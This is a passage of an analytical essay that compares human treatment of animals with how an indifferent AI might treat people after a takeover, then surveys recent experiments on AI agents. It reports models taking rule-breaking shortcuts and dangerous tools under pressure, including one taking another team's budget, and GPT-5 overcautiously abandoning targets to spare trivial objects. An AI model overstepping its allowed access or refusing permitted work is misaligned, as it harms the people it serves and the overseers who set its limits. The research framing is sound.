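The record of how people treat animals partly supports the claim that more capable agents do less harm, in cases where the gentler method was also cheaper. People often failed to use that method, as some South African farmers did with guard dogs and collars, road departments with flow devices, and longline crews with streamer lines. An AI that compared costs carefully would have chosen the gentler method in each case, even if it did not care about the animals. It would also have used the right amount of bait on Rat Island.

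The same AI would be just as quick to find cheaper ways to kill. Sparing wild horses on public land and wolves in Idaho cost more than it saved, so an indifferent agent would have killed the horses, and would have shot the wolves if that was cheaper.

Gentle methods also exist partly because somebody cared enough to develop or pay for them, as the sponsors of the South African trial did. An indifferent AI would discover a gentle method only while looking for a cheap one.

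Where sparing animals cost more, it nearly always took concern for the animals, laws or pressure from buyers, as with wild horses, Europe's wolves and dolphins. The people killing these animals could be indifferent, because others cared and had the power to intervene. Nobody would have that power over an AI that had defeated humanity and had no rivals. Bales argues similarly in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that people who care about humanity's survival now make many of the world's decisions, which helps protect against extinction, and that a takeover would remove this safeguard.

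Animals have also been safe in places that people could not reach or did not want. Rats were safe on most of South Georgia until helicopters could drop poison there. An AI with cheap robots might find very few places not worth using.

People differ from wild animals in ways that could help or hurt them. They can bargain with an AI, but they can also build weapons and rival AIs, which gives a weak AI more reason to attack them. Human industry has always had to leave the air breathable and the climate mild enough for crops, which has protected wild animals as well. An AI that runs on electricity needs neither, so its own needs would not protect people in the same way.

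The largest difference from the animal cases is that developers try to train AIs not to harm people, and AIs learn much of what they know from human writing. An AI may therefore start out with some concern for people. The animal record is evidence of how agents behave when they are indifferent or care a little, but not of which attitude an AI will have.

### Tests of current AI agents

Since 2025, several research groups have offered AI agents a harmful and a harmless route to the same goal. Few such experiments exist so far, and none involves an AI with real power over people.

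*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave models the role of a manager who had to choose between meeting a target in a way that harmed people and missing it safely. OpenAI's GPT-4o avoided harming people 44% of the time and the newer GPT-5 about 88%. But GPT-5 also gave up its target in more than half of a second set of scenarios, where meeting it would harm only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. It may have learned to avoid anything that looks like harm rather than to weigh how much the harm matters.

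All the models in that test became more cautious when the harmful option hurt a larger share of people, and several became more willing to choose it when the benefit was larger. An agent with a w above zero would respond the same way.

The results for animals are less encouraging. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to book outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. The closest match for each request was an outing that harmed animals, such as a bullfight in Seville, but the list always included harmless alternatives. The researchers also swapped prices, ratings and the order of the list, so that a low price could not explain the choice. Random picks would have been harmless 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 booked a harmless outing 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did so between 19% and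 40% of the time.

The test included older and newer models from the same companies:

| Model | Harmless bookings for an ordinary company | Harmless bookings for a company that says it values animals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (older) | 37% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 (newer) | 19% | at least 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (older) | 36% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash (newer) | 21% | 69% |

The newer models in the table harmed animals more often than the older ones without a prompt about values, and less often with one. This fits the idea that more capable agents are better at serving whatever concern their employer or customer has. It doesn't show that the newer models care less about animals, because a travel agent who books a bullfight may just be giving the customer what they asked for. Brazilek and colleagues did not test how often human travel agents would do the same.

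The models' concern also seems to follow public opinion. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. Across the 13 scenarios, they spared animals more often when more of the public discussion of the activity was about animal welfare. Tuna buyers were similarly selective, protecting dolphins but ignoring sharks.

Two other experiments tested what happens when the harmless method stops working. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko gave ten models office tasks that they could finish by an approved method or by a shortcut. When the rules forbade the shortcut but the approved method worked, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the approved method was blocked, they took it in 37 of 210. In one such task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team's budget to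 keep a service running, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference.

A working alternative prevented most of the violations, which supports the version of the capability claim in which more options lead an agent to do less harm. But the shortcuts broke rules and mostly did not hurt anyone weaker.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave models a safe tool that always returned an error and a dangerous one that worked, then sent messages that put them under growing pressure to finish. It also warned them about the consequences of using the dangerous tool. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the dangerous tool in 79% of cases. OpenAI's o4-mini chose it in 16% of cases when the tool's name sounded harmful and in 59% when the name sounded innocent, even though the warnings were the same. In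 these tests, a model's general capability was only weakly related to how often it chose the dangerous tool.

These experiments are only weak evidence about an indifferent AI, because developers had trained the models to avoid some kinds of harm. That training also changes from one generation to the next, so when a newer model does less harm, greater capability and greater concern for people would explain it equally well. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give models of different capability the same training and vary only how much harder the harmless route is than the harmful one.
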